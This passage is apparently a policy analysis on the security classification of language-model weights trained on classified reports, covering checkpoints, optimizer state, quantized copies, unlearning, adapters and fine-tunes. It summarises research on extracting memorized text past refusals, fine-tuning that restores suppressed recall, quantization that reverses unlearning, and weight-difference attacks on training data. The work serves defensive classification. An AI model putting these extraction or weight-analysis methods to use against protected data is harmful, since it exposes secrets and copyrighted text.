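Larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while most of the book was not extractable from the 8-billion-parameter version. But models of similar size can memorize very different amounts of the same text. About 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4 to 6 per cent from two models of similar size by other developers. An agency therefore can't apply the result for one model to another.

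Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders can only send them prompts, and their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. For *Harry Potter*, they recovered nearly the whole book from one model, most of it from two others, and part of the first chapter from the fourth. Two of the models complied without any attempt to get around their safeguards. Most attempts on other books recovered little. The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them, but they show that a model's usual refusals are poor evidence that its weights contain no memorized text.

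### A dispute over fine-tuning

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can bring back text that a model normally withholds. They fine-tuned three leading models on one set of books to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books outside that set. The models reproduced runs of more than 460 words from those books verbatim. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels brought out text by more than 30 other authors.

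The paper's main claim is that models reproduced up to 85 or 90 per cent of some books. Cooper argues that the measurement is invalid. It counts any match of five or more words, pooled from 100 attempts at every passage, and five words can easily match by chance. The summaries also supply names, events and some of the original wording, which a capable model could reassemble without having memorized anything. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training as a control, which the team did not do. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real books, it still scored 19.4 per cent on this measure for *The Handmaid's Tale*.

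Liu and colleagues do report other controls. A model's output for one book scored an average of 11 per cent against an unrelated book, compared with 35 to 49 per cent in the main experiments. This indicates how often matches occur by chance, but it doesn't test whether the summaries leaked the answers. Their breakdown also supports part of Cooper's criticism. In the cross-author experiments, 77 per cent of the words counted as recovered came from matches of only five to nine words.

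Cooper's objections to the percentages are convincing, but Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction. These passages matter most for classification, because a single 400-word passage from a Secret report would justify the marking. The team also compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The version before chat training reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words exactly. Chat training suppressed most of the recall, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought much of it back. The percentages for this experiment use the disputed measure, but the pattern suggests that chat training hid the text without removing it. Anyone who stole the laboratory's weights could fine-tune them in the same way.

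### Why a failed extraction test proves little

The laboratory could run the basic extraction test on all its reports. They contain about 40 million tokens, or 400,000 separate passages of 100 tokens, and each passage needs only one run through the model. If the model reproduced none of them, the result would be useful, but it would cover only exact continuations from one kind of prompt.

A test for exact copies can miss a memorized passage if the model changes the wording slightly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact text, but its most likely continuation was slightly different, so the simplest test, which checks only that continuation, missed the passage. Counting two close variants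 as well raised the chance to 36 per cent. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near copy was over 85 per cent. A near copy of a Secret paragraph would usually reveal the same classified information.

Finding near copies by repeated sampling can take many attempts. If a model produces one in every 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance and about 100,000 to estimate the rate reliably. In the same paper, Cooper and colleagues propose searching the most likely continuations instead, which takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. This search gives a guaranteed minimum for the risk, so a high result proves there is a problem, but a result of zero doesn't rule one out.

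Longer prompts can also extract more memorized text. In the 2025 book experiments, 50-token prompts could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and 800-token prompts could extract nearly 80 per cent. A tester who had tried only short prompts would have missed most of what the model had memorized. An adversary may not have 800 tokens of a Secret report, but a former employee could reconstruct the standard headings and summaries that open many reports.

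Someone who has both the public model and the fine-tuned one can also compare their weights or answers, which may reveal more than either model alone. The laboratory's tests use the methods of 2026, but its marking lasts until 2051. An adversary who copied the file today could keep it and try new methods as researchers publish them.

A test that recovers no classified data is still useful if the testers tried several methods and showed that those methods work. They can show this with canaries, which are invented passages inserted into the training data. If the testers can recover canaries that appeared ten times but not those that appeared once, they know roughly how often a passage must appear for their methods to detect it. If they can't recover any canaries, their failure to recover real reports is very weak evidence that the weights don't reveal them.

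### Whether differential privacy can give a usable bound

Differential privacy offers a different kind of evidence, because it limits what any attack can learn, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training process. For each report in a batch, the training program calculates how that report would change the weights, cuts the change down to a maximum size, and then adds random noise to the total. The result is a guarantee about any one report:

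```
P(outcome with the report) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ
```

Here P is a probability, and an outcome is anything an attacker might learn from the finished weights. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one report can change the odds of an outcome, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Smaller values of both give stronger protection but usually make the model less capable.

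Suppose one report contains a code name that an attacker would have a one-in-a-billion chance of recovering from a model trained without the report. With ε at 1, training on the report can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a billion, plus δ. With ε at 8, the limit is about 3 in a million, plus δ. A δ of one in 100,000 is larger than either figure, so it makes up most of the limit in both cases. The laboratory would need to set δ far below the level of risk it was willing to accept.

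More seriously, the guarantee covers only one report at a time. If the code name appears in ten reports, the effective ε is ten times as large. If ε starts at 1, the multiplier rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, and δ grows as well. Intelligence archives contain many facts that appear in multiple reports, and a model is most likely to learn these. The laboratory could treat all the reports about one source or operation as a single unit, but it would first have to identify them all, and it would need much more noise for the same protection.

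If the laboratory plans for it before training, differential privacy can give a usable bound on how much the weights reveal about a secret that appears in only one or two reports. It can't do this for an archive's recurring subjects, which are probably what the agency wants the model to know. No public classification rule sets an acceptable value of ε, so an original classification authority would have to choose one and justify it.

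### Whether weights count as records

Lawyers have been arguing about a similar question in privacy law. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released interim guidance on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The guidance, shared across intelligence agencies (Intelligence Community, 2024), covers information they collect under Executive Order 12333, especially information about US persons (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American organisations). Each agency handles this information under guidelines approved by the Attorney General.

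Under the guidance, an agency that acquires a commercial model generally does not "collect" its training data. It may be collecting the data if it can recover it in its original form and has the authority and intention to do so. If the agency fine-tunes a model on covered information, it must follow its existing guidelines, including any rules on searching, keeping and sharing that information. The rules for searching the original data may then apply to the model's prompts. The guidance does not authorise an agency to share a fine-tuned model with another agency, which needs separate consideration.

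In *The Collection Fallacy* (*Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, 2026), Feldman replies that these rules make no sense for weights. The rules assume separate records that staff can find, share and delete, but a model turns its training data into statistical patterns. An agency that had to delete one document might have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove a document's influence without retraining. Everyone who used the model might also need permission to see all its training data. Feldman expects cautious agencies to stop training their own models and buy commercial ones that they can't inspect.

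Feldman accepts that models sometimes memorize text but considers the risk manageable. The article proposes a safe harbour for models that pass tests for memorization and filter personal information out of their answers. Legal duties would depend on what users see, not on how the data influenced the weights.

Feldman's argument is about privacy and doesn't mention classification, but part of it applies to classified models. Nobody can mark the paragraphs of a weights file or delete one report from it, and a strict rule will make agencies less willing to train their own models. The central claim doesn't apply, because the classification order protects information in any form, including a new one, so a secret can be in the weights even if no record is. Feldman's solution, a filter, doesn't apply either, because it protects information from people who use the model through the agency's system,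 but someone who steals the weights can run them without it. For a classified file, the important question is what a skilled adversary with plenty of time could get from the weights.

European courts and regulators have also had to decide whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that lyrics memorized in a model's weights could be infringing copies, as could lyrics in its answers. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

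A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Liu and colleagues quote the court's finding that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained." They argue that the court might well have decided differently if it had seen evidence of copies in the weights. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

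The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the courts considered different models, evidence and laws, and the Munich claimants could show that simple prompts produced their lyrics. Neither decision has authority over United States classification. Copyright also protects an author's expression, while classification protects the information itself, so a model that had learned a secret without memorizing any sentence about it could pass a copyright test and still reveal classified information.

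The closest European parallel is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which advises the European Union's national privacy regulators. In December 2024 the Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, or getting the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A classification authority could adopt much the same test, but the attacker would be a foreign intelligence service with the complete weights and years to work on them, and far fewer models would pass.

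### A blanket rule or a test

The simplest policy is to give weights the highest classification level of anything in their training data. An engineer can apply this rule from the list of training files in a few minutes, and two engineers will get the same answer. It also protects against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. In the Defense Department, an original classification authority would have to approve the rule first.

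Classifying a model at the level of its most sensitive training data leads to over-classification. A single Top Secret report in the training data could make the whole model unavailable to most of the people it was built for, regardless of what engineers later learned about the model. The rule also treats a model trained on a report once the same as one that can reproduce the report's text.

Under a test-based rule, a model's classification depends on what its weights can reveal. This is closer to the wording of the order, and it gives engineers a reason to remove duplicates and sensitive reports before training. But every test needs cleared specialists, computing time and a list of what to look for, and new files made from the model may need tests too. A memorized passage can also pass to a student model through its teacher's answers. The most serious drawback is the risk of classifying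 a model too low, because an agency can later lower a classification that was too high but can't recall a model that an adversary has already copied.

The intelligence agencies' directive combines the two approaches, although its marking rules apply to a system's output. If a system has a reasonable potential to reveal its classified data, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires staff to mark the output at the highest level of everything the system has been exposed to, unless classification guidance supports a different marking. If it has no such potential, they mark the output as they would comparable work done without AI. The system must also run on computers approved for any data it could reveal. The directive leaves the classification level of the weights themselves to an original classification authority.

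The evidence favours classifying all weights trained directly on classified text, with narrow exceptions. Extraction tests are better at detecting memorization than at ruling it out, so a test that recovers nothing should not be enough to lower a marking. An authority could reasonably make an exception for a file if records prove that it was saved before the model trained on any classified report. It could also consider one for a model trained with strong differential privacy on reports that share few secrets, if testers recovered their canaries from an ordinary training run but not from this one.

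## Checkpoints and quantized copies

A single training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and engineers often make a quantized copy as soon as the run ends. To classify these files, an engineer needs to know which reports the model had trained on before each checkpoint, and whether rounding the weights during quantization removes anything the model learned from those reports.

### Checkpoints before and after the first report

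The laboratory's checkpoint from step 0 is the public model unchanged, and a matching hash proves it. If the program saved the file in a different format, the hashes won't match, and someone will have to compare the weights directly.

The step number alone is not enough to determine how much training a checkpoint has had. If engineers start a second run from the finished model, the counter usually resets to zero, so the second run's "step 0" file contains the final weights from the first run.

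Research on memorization suggests that, even after training on the reports begins, a later checkpoint can be less sensitive than an earlier one. For *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, researchers planted known passages in the training data and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Memorization of passages planted 256 times rose as the copies appeared in training, peaked after the last copy and then declined. The finished model retained less of the passages when they appeared only early in training than when they appeared late.

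Suppose the laboratory trained the model on a particular report at step 450. The checkpoint from step 500 was saved only 50 steps later, but by step 2,000 the model has trained on another 15,000 reports. The earlier checkpoint may therefore reproduce text from the report that the finished model no longer does.

A model can also begin to reproduce text it seemed to have forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes email addresses that researchers could extract at one checkpoint, but not at a later one, and then could extract again. In some cases the model had meanwhile trained on other text that shared words with the forgotten address. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2023) studied models that several organisations train together without pooling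 their data. They found that copies saved partway through training could leak more than the final model, and that models retained secrets most strongly just after a training round that included those secrets.

The most detailed study covers Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the training data and many checkpoints. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares passages that the finished models had memorized with similar passages that they hadn't. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two groups began to separate after 256 steps for passages that appeared more than five times in the data and after 1,000 steps for rarer ones, both within the first one per cent of training. By step 10,000, the model's first guess was right for more than 80 per cent of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost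 double the rate for the others. The model's grammar was only then reaching a first plateau, so a checkpoint too crude to be useful may still have memorized text.

Eichin and colleagues also estimated how the rest of the training data affects a memorized passage. The other data tends to overwrite frequently repeated passages, which survive because they keep reappearing, but it has little effect on rare ones. An agency therefore can't assume that later training will erase a report that appeared only once in the training data. But the researchers studied only 32 passages of each kind and chose the memorized ones from those still present at the end, so they couldn't estimate how many others the models learned and lost.

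*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that most of what an early Pythia checkpoint had memorized was also in the finished model, but the early checkpoint lacked much of what the finished model memorized. A clean result from an early checkpoint, such as step 500, would therefore be weak evidence that later ones, such as step 2,000, are also clean.

Most of these models trained for far longer than the laboratory's 2,000 steps, so their figures don't apply to it. The general pattern is still a reason to give every checkpoint saved after the first report the same presumption that the laboratory applied to its finished weights. Each checkpoint needs its own list of sources. If the laboratory recorded the order of its reports, the list for step 500 should name only the 5,000 used by then. A report with an unusually long classification period that was first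 used at step 1,300 doesn't affect the declassification date of the first two checkpoints made from reports. A laboratory could train on its most sensitive reports last to keep them out of the earlier checkpoints, but the finished model would then probably retain them better.

### Optimizer state, gradients and logs

A training program saves the optimizer state along with the weights so that it can resume a run after a crash. The optimizer state records how the weights have been changing. AdamW, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the recent gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch of text) and one of their squares. If the program stores both averages in 32 bits, the laboratory's optimizer state takes up 560 GB, four times as much as the weights.

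At common settings, the program multiplies the first average by 0.9 and the second by 0.999 at every step before adding the new gradient's contribution. About 90 per cent of the first average therefore comes from the last 22 batches, or 220 reports. The second average fades so slowly that at step 2,000 it still blends contributions from every report in the run.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much text an attacker could recover from optimizer state. Even the Pythia release leaves these files out. But Rashid and colleagues describe earlier attacks, including one called LAMP, that recovered text from gradients. In many models, the gradient for the table of input tokens is zero for every token that wasn't in the batch, so that part alone shows which tokens the batch contained. Averaging gradients over many steps makes recovery much harder.

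Training programs normally discard gradients after each step, but debugging tools and crash dumps can save them. In the laboratory's run, a saved gradient comes from only ten reports, so staff should protect it as carefully as the reports. Optimizer state should get the same marking as the checkpoint saved with it. Both recommendations are inferences from the "contains or reveals" test.

Logs are easier to classify because a reviewer can read them and mark them like any other document. A log of the average error at each step probably reveals nothing about the reports. Other logs include file names, sample answers or the text that caused a crash. Some record the model's error on each report, so a reader can see exactly which reports the laboratory used. The program may also keep a cache of the reports converted into token numbers. Anyone with the public model's vocabulary can convert the numbers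 back into text, so the cache is a copy of the reports and is Secret.

### When the weights themselves are classified

If an authority has classified a model for what it can do, early checkpoints may not qualify for classification. Suppose the classified element is the ability to find flaws in military networks, and the classification guide sets a threshold of 30 out of 100 planted flaws in a fixed test. If the laboratory's five checkpoints find 3, 9, 24, 41 and 58 flaws, the guide covers only the last two. Without a stated threshold, two engineers could reasonably disagree about the third checkpoint.

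The guide should also specify whether to test the checkpoint as saved or after some further training. Someone who stole the checkpoint that found 24 flaws might get it past 30 by training it on a little public data, and the optimizer state would let them resume training exactly where the laboratory stopped. An authority could reasonably lower the threshold to allow for this. The DoD cybersecurity guide recommends reviewing an AI system's data types and impact level at least at every re-authorisation, but a training run can cross a capability threshold in an afternoon.

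A checkpoint that falls below the threshold is still Secret if its training run used Secret reports.

### Rounding the weights

To make a 4-bit copy, a program divides the weights into small blocks and replaces each weight with a whole number. For example, if the whole numbers run from −7 to 7 and the largest weight in a block of four is 0.70, the program sets the step between values at 0.70 ÷ 7, or 0.1.

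| Original weight | Whole number stored | Value the copy uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |

The quantized file holds the whole numbers and the step sizes. The whole numbers shrink the laboratory's model from 140 GB to 35 GB. The step sizes add about 2 GB if the program stores one 16-bit step size for every 64 weights.

Quantizing a model is better described as "generating in new form" than as duplication, which under the order is not derivative classification. Rounding changes almost every value in the file, nobody can restore the original from the result, and the copy gives slightly different answers. The argument for calling it duplication is that, as with a blurred photocopy of a Secret page, a machine makes the copy and nobody restates anything.

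A quantized copy keeps its source's classification level and declassification date whether it is treated as a duplicate or as a derivative that reveals the same information. The level could differ only if rounding destroyed the classified information, and the evidence suggests it does not. The laboratory should use a derivative marking, because only that marking records who made the copy and which file it came from.

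### How much survives

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) reported that rounding a very small language model from 32 bits to 8 left its accuracy and its memorized secrets intact. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested the same question on Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. Sasi prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of passages known to be memorized and checked whether they reproduced the next 32, whereas the usual extraction test uses 50 tokens for each half. The largest model kept more than 99 per cent of its memorized passages at 8 bits. With the best of three 4-bit methods, it kept 72 per cent of them and about 96 per cent of its general ability to predict text.

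The three models tested kept 39, 27 and 72 per cent in order of size, which is weak evidence for Sasi's claim that larger models keep more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, and Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, provide better evidence for the laboratory. Both teams used 7-billion-parameter models trained further on particular texts, and scored how closely the models' continuations matched the *Harry Potter* novels and a set of BBC news articles.

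| Test | Before rounding | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasi, exact passages reproduced (%) | 83.0 | 82.6 | 59.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, novels (score out of 100) | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, news (score out of 100) | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Abitante and colleagues, novels (score out of 100) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| Abitante and colleagues, news (score out of 100) | 56.9 | 57.4 | 46.4 |

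Some overlap occurs by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit models that had never trained on the texts scored 13.6 for the novels and 18.5 for the news. The 4-bit copies of the trained models scored much higher.

Sasi found that models always lost memorized text faster than general ability. Zhang and colleagues' results are mixed. Their novels model lost about 15 per cent of its score for reproducing text but about 25 per cent of its score on questions about related material. Either way, losing only some of the memorized text doesn't help the laboratory, because nobody can choose which passages the rounding removes.

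### Unlearning and its reversal

If a Top Secret report gets into the laboratory's training run by mistake, engineers may try unlearning, because retraining is expensive. Unlearning means training the finished model a little further to make it worse at predicting that report. Engineers usually train it on other material at the same time to keep it useful. A test that then recovers nothing from the report may not justify marking the model Secret again.

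Zhang and colleagues found that rounding can undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. With one method, rounding raised the score for reproducing the novels from 13.0 to 75.6. Three different 4-bit tools gave similar results, while 8-bit copies behaved much like the unrounded models.

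Suppose unlearning moves the second weight in the table from 0.31 to 0.33. The 4-bit copy stores 3 in both cases, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, so 0.31 and 0.33 round to different values. Unlearning makes very small changes because larger ones would damage the rest of the model.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how 4-bit quantization affects unlearning in a 7-billion-parameter model. Unlearning moved each weight by an average of 0.00003, while the gap between adjacent 4-bit values was about 0.27. More than 99.9 per cent of the weights therefore rounded to the same value as before unlearning, and the model's score for reproducing news text rose from 0 to 24.4 after quantization. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that when two standard unlearning methods were applied to a smaller model, less than 1 per cent of the updated weights changed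 by at least half a quantization step.

Other results suggest that whether rounding reverses unlearning depends on how each is done. Abitante and colleagues describe the same failure, but their own figures show almost no recovery at 4 bits. With two methods designed to keep the model useful, the score for the novels was zero both before and after rounding. For the news articles, four of the six methods had cut the score by more than half, and rounding raised none of those scores by a full point. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) used adapters for unlearning and then simulated 4-bit rounding. For the four methods that had worked, accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 4.6 to 18.9 times, although from very low levels. When they merged the adapter into the model and used a real 4-bit tool, they saw no recovery.

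Several teams have proposed fixes. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to fewer parts of the model, which cut one method's 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4 but in another case reduced the model's score on a test of general facts to zero. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the weights less sensitive to rounding, but most of its 4-bit scores for the news articles stayed above 20. Khan and Sohel's method prevented recovery but also destroyed most of the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep. Mishra and Mehreen's own figures show little benefit from their method.

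Two other unlearning methods seem to lose less of their effect after quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after 4-bit rounding, reproduction of news text rose by under 5 points and reproduction of book text did not rise, although answers to questions about the news recovered by about 9 points. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits. These results come from public benchmarks, where the researchers know exactly what to look for.

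A lower score after rounding can also be misleading, because rounding can make a model write worse without removing what it knows. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested 150 unlearned models and found that rounding reduced some standard scores in many of them. The paper's alternative test feeds the unlearned model's internal signals into the original model and checks whether the original can still produce the answer from them.

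For classification, the unlearned 16-bit file is as much of a problem as the 4-bit copy. A secret that reappears after rounding was in the 16-bit file all along, and anyone who steals that file can round its weights in a few minutes. The model trained on the Top Secret report should stay Top Secret after unlearning unless an original classification authority decides otherwise. Before deciding, the authority should see tests of the model at every precision that common tools offer. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which evaluates unlearning methods and the tests for them, recommends keeping such stress tests for the final audit before deployment.

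The laboratory has a more reliable remedy if it kept its checkpoints and recorded the order of the reports. It can go back to the last checkpoint before the mistake and repeat the training without the Top Secret report.

### Pruned copies

Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights that contribute little, or setting them to zero. Sasi cites work by Gupta and colleagues (2025) showing that pruning reduces memorization. Eichin and colleagues suppressed chosen memorized passages by altering a small set of weights, but they knew which passages they were looking for. Less memorization doesn't show that every secret is gone, so a pruned copy should keep its source's marking. Engineers often retrain a pruned model to restore its quality, and any classified text they use for this belongs on the list of sources.

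### Rulings and common mistakes

These rulings assume that the 20,000 reports are the only reason for classifying the model. All except the ruling on step 0 also presume that weights trained on the reports reveal some of their contents.

| File | Ruling | "Derived From" line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Unclassified in itself; handle at the system's level until a transfer review | None |
| Step 500 | Secret | Multiple Sources, listing the first 5,000 reports |
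| Step 1,000 | Secret | Multiple Sources, listing the first 10,000 reports |
| Step 1,500 | Secret | Multiple Sources, listing the first 15,000 reports |
| Step 2,000 | Secret | Multiple Sources, listing all 20,000 reports |
| 4-bit copy | Secret, with the same declassification date as step 2,000 | The step 2,000 file |

The most common mistake is probably to mark the finished model and forget the files that software saved automatically. A training program may write a checkpoint to shared storage every 500 steps, and a separate system may back up that storage every night. Nobody opens these files, so the missing markings go unnoticed. Backups can also easily outlast the 180 days the rules allow for working papers without full markings. The training program should write the marking into each file's header and name when it saves the file.

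Deletion causes a similar problem, because an engineer who deletes an old checkpoint may leave its optimizer state, token cache and nightly backup in place.

A 4-bit copy is easier to steal than the 16-bit original because it takes a quarter of the time to transfer and runs on cheaper machines. People may overlook this and assume that the copy is less sensitive because it is smaller and less exact.

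Quantization can add classified information to an unclassified model. Some 4-bit tools run sample text through the model to decide how to round the weights. The samples usually come from public sources such as Wikipedia, but an engineer who wants the copy to work well on intelligence reports might use real reports. A 4-bit copy of the step 0 model made this way would depend on those reports as well as on public data. The rounding could carry very little of the reports into the file, but the engineer should list them as sources and ask an original classification authority whether the copy is classified.

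## Fine-tuned models, adapters and merged models

A fine-tune has two sources, a base model and a new set of training data, and they may have different classification levels. In its own run, the laboratory fine-tuned a public model on Secret reports, so an engineer has to ask what someone could learn about the reports from the new weights. Another team might later train the resulting Secret model further on public manuals. An engineer would then have to ask how much of the Secret model is left after the extra training.

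### A public model trained on classified reports

Because anyone can download the laboratory's public model, someone who steals the finished weights can subtract the public weights from them. If a weight is 0.3120 in the public model and 0.3125 in the finished one, training on the reports caused the change of 0.0005. The subtraction removes what the model had already learned from public text, leaving 70 billion small changes that all come from the Secret run. A thief with the checkpoints from steps 500 and 1,000 could compare them to find changes that mostly reflect the 5,000 reports used between those steps.

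In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with the original and fine-tuned weights but none of the training data. Their method, SELECT, calculates how training on each passage in a pool of public text would shift the original weights. It then picks passages whose combined shift points in the same direction as the difference between the two sets of weights. If the task needs labels, such as the topic of a news story, the fine-tuned model supplies them. The team then trained a new model on the chosen passages to see how useful they were.

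| Task of the fine-tuned model | Trained on random public text | Trained on text chosen by SELECT | Trained on the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, sorting news stories (accuracy, %) | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| DBPedia, sorting factual articles (accuracy, %) | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| MSMARCO, predicting web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

SELECT finds public text that serves a similar purpose to the training data, but it does not recover the original documents. In the MSMARCO experiment, the chosen passages were hardly more similar to the real data than random ones. On a smaller model, ranking passages by probability gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's 2.61.

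The method is more worrying if the pool contains some of the real training data. As the share of real data grew, the chosen text came closer to the original dataset, and Morris and colleagues suggest that an adversary might be able to locate the real documents this way. A foreign service could try this on a mix of genuine and forged reports.

Weight differences can also reveal what the reports are about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, including some trained on false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its original and compared the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. When they converted the average difference into words, the top words for one baking model included "Culinary". When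 they added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text much like its training data.

An AI agent that had these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only chat with the two models. The traces were much weaker when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and ordinary chat training left few or none. Training on a specialised field fell in between, and training on a varied set of 20,000 intelligence reports probably would too. Training on reports about a single weapons programme would leave traces closer to those in the baking models.

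A subject can be classified even when nobody can recover a sentence about it from the model. For example, someone who can tell from a model's activations that an agency has thousands of reports on one foreign ministry may be able to infer that the agency has a source there.

### What makes fine-tuning memorize more

How much text a fine-tune memorizes depends partly on how engineers train it. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned models on student essays, clinical cases and invented job applications, and measured how well the models retained personal details. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, increased memorization, as did training past the point where the model scored best on new text. Stopping at that point removed much of the memorization but helped least with rare, unpredictable details. A code name in an otherwise routine report is this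 kind of detail.

The researchers also found more memorization with small datasets. In contrast, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) concludes that small, specialised datasets may reduce memorization but don't eliminate the risk. Some standard precautions provide very little protection. In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), weight decay, a common setting that discourages large weights, changed the accuracy of membership tests on fine-tuned models by less than 0.01.

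To reduce memorization, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and penalise the main model whenever it assigns a word in the other half a much higher probability than the reference model does. This brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. But the method assumes that each secret appears in only one half. In an intelligence archive, a fact repeated in dozens of reports would probably be in both, so the reference model would learn it too and the penalty would not apply. The laboratory could use the method to reduce the damage from a theft, but not to justify a lower marking.

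### Marking an adapter separately from its base

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For each table of weights it changes, the calculation is:

```
W' = W + B × A
```

W is the frozen table of weights from the base model, and B and A are much smaller tables that training adjusts. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized table of changes to add to W. An adapter is therefore a compact form of the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned model, so a thief who has it doesn't need to subtract one model's weights from the other's to find that difference.

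The laboratory's adapter can't produce text without its base model, but this doesn't make it harmless, because the base is public. The case for calling it harmless would be stronger if the base were secret, although an adapter may reveal something about its training data even to someone who can't run it.

In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for one small model on 18 public datasets in five subject areas, such as medicine and computer code. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify the subject area of adapters trained on datasets that were not used to train the classifier. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

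| What the classifier could use | Correct subject area (%) | 95% interval, allowing for related runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's weights alone | 42 | 19–64 |
| Activations of the base with the adapter | 61 | 42–81 |
| Answers from the base with the adapter | 64 | 42–86 |

The interval for the weights alone includes 20 per cent, so this result could be chance. But Rane used only summary measurements, such as the size of the changes in each layer, and discarded much of the information in the adapter. Rane cites work by Putterman and colleagues on networks that take LoRA weights directly as input and predict facts about the training data, including whether it contained particular items.

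In another of Rane's tests, the classifier used only the weights and always matched an adapter to others trained on the same dataset, even when most of the examples were different. All the adapters had the same base model and training settings, which would make matching easier. Still, an adversary with some leaked reports from one collection could train an adapter on them and look for other adapters that match it.

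The rules don't prevent an adapter from having a different marking from its base, since the two are separate files and the "contains or reveals" test applies to each. An adapter is also similar to the classified addendum that the executive order prefers, because the base holds the public material and the adapter holds everything learned from the reports. Engineers have to choose this arrangement before training, and they should keep the base's hash to prove that the frozen weights never changed.

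The laboratory's adapter is Secret. It was trained directly on all 20,000 reports, so it gets the same presumption, list of sources and declassification date as the finished model.

### A classified model trained on public data

Suppose a team trains the finished Secret model on 5,000 public maintenance manuals. Each training step changes the weights so that the model predicts the manuals better. No step trains the model to stop predicting the reports, so it loses that ability only as a side effect. If the team uses an adapter instead, the Secret weights don't change, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

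Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested almost this situation on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models first learned email addresses from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron, then trained on Wikipedia text until they could recall fewer of them. For the attack, the researchers had each model generate addresses, kept those to which it assigned the highest probability, and trained a new adapter on them. Without the researchers supplying any real addresses for the attack, the models then produced 6 to 21 percentage points more of the correct ones.

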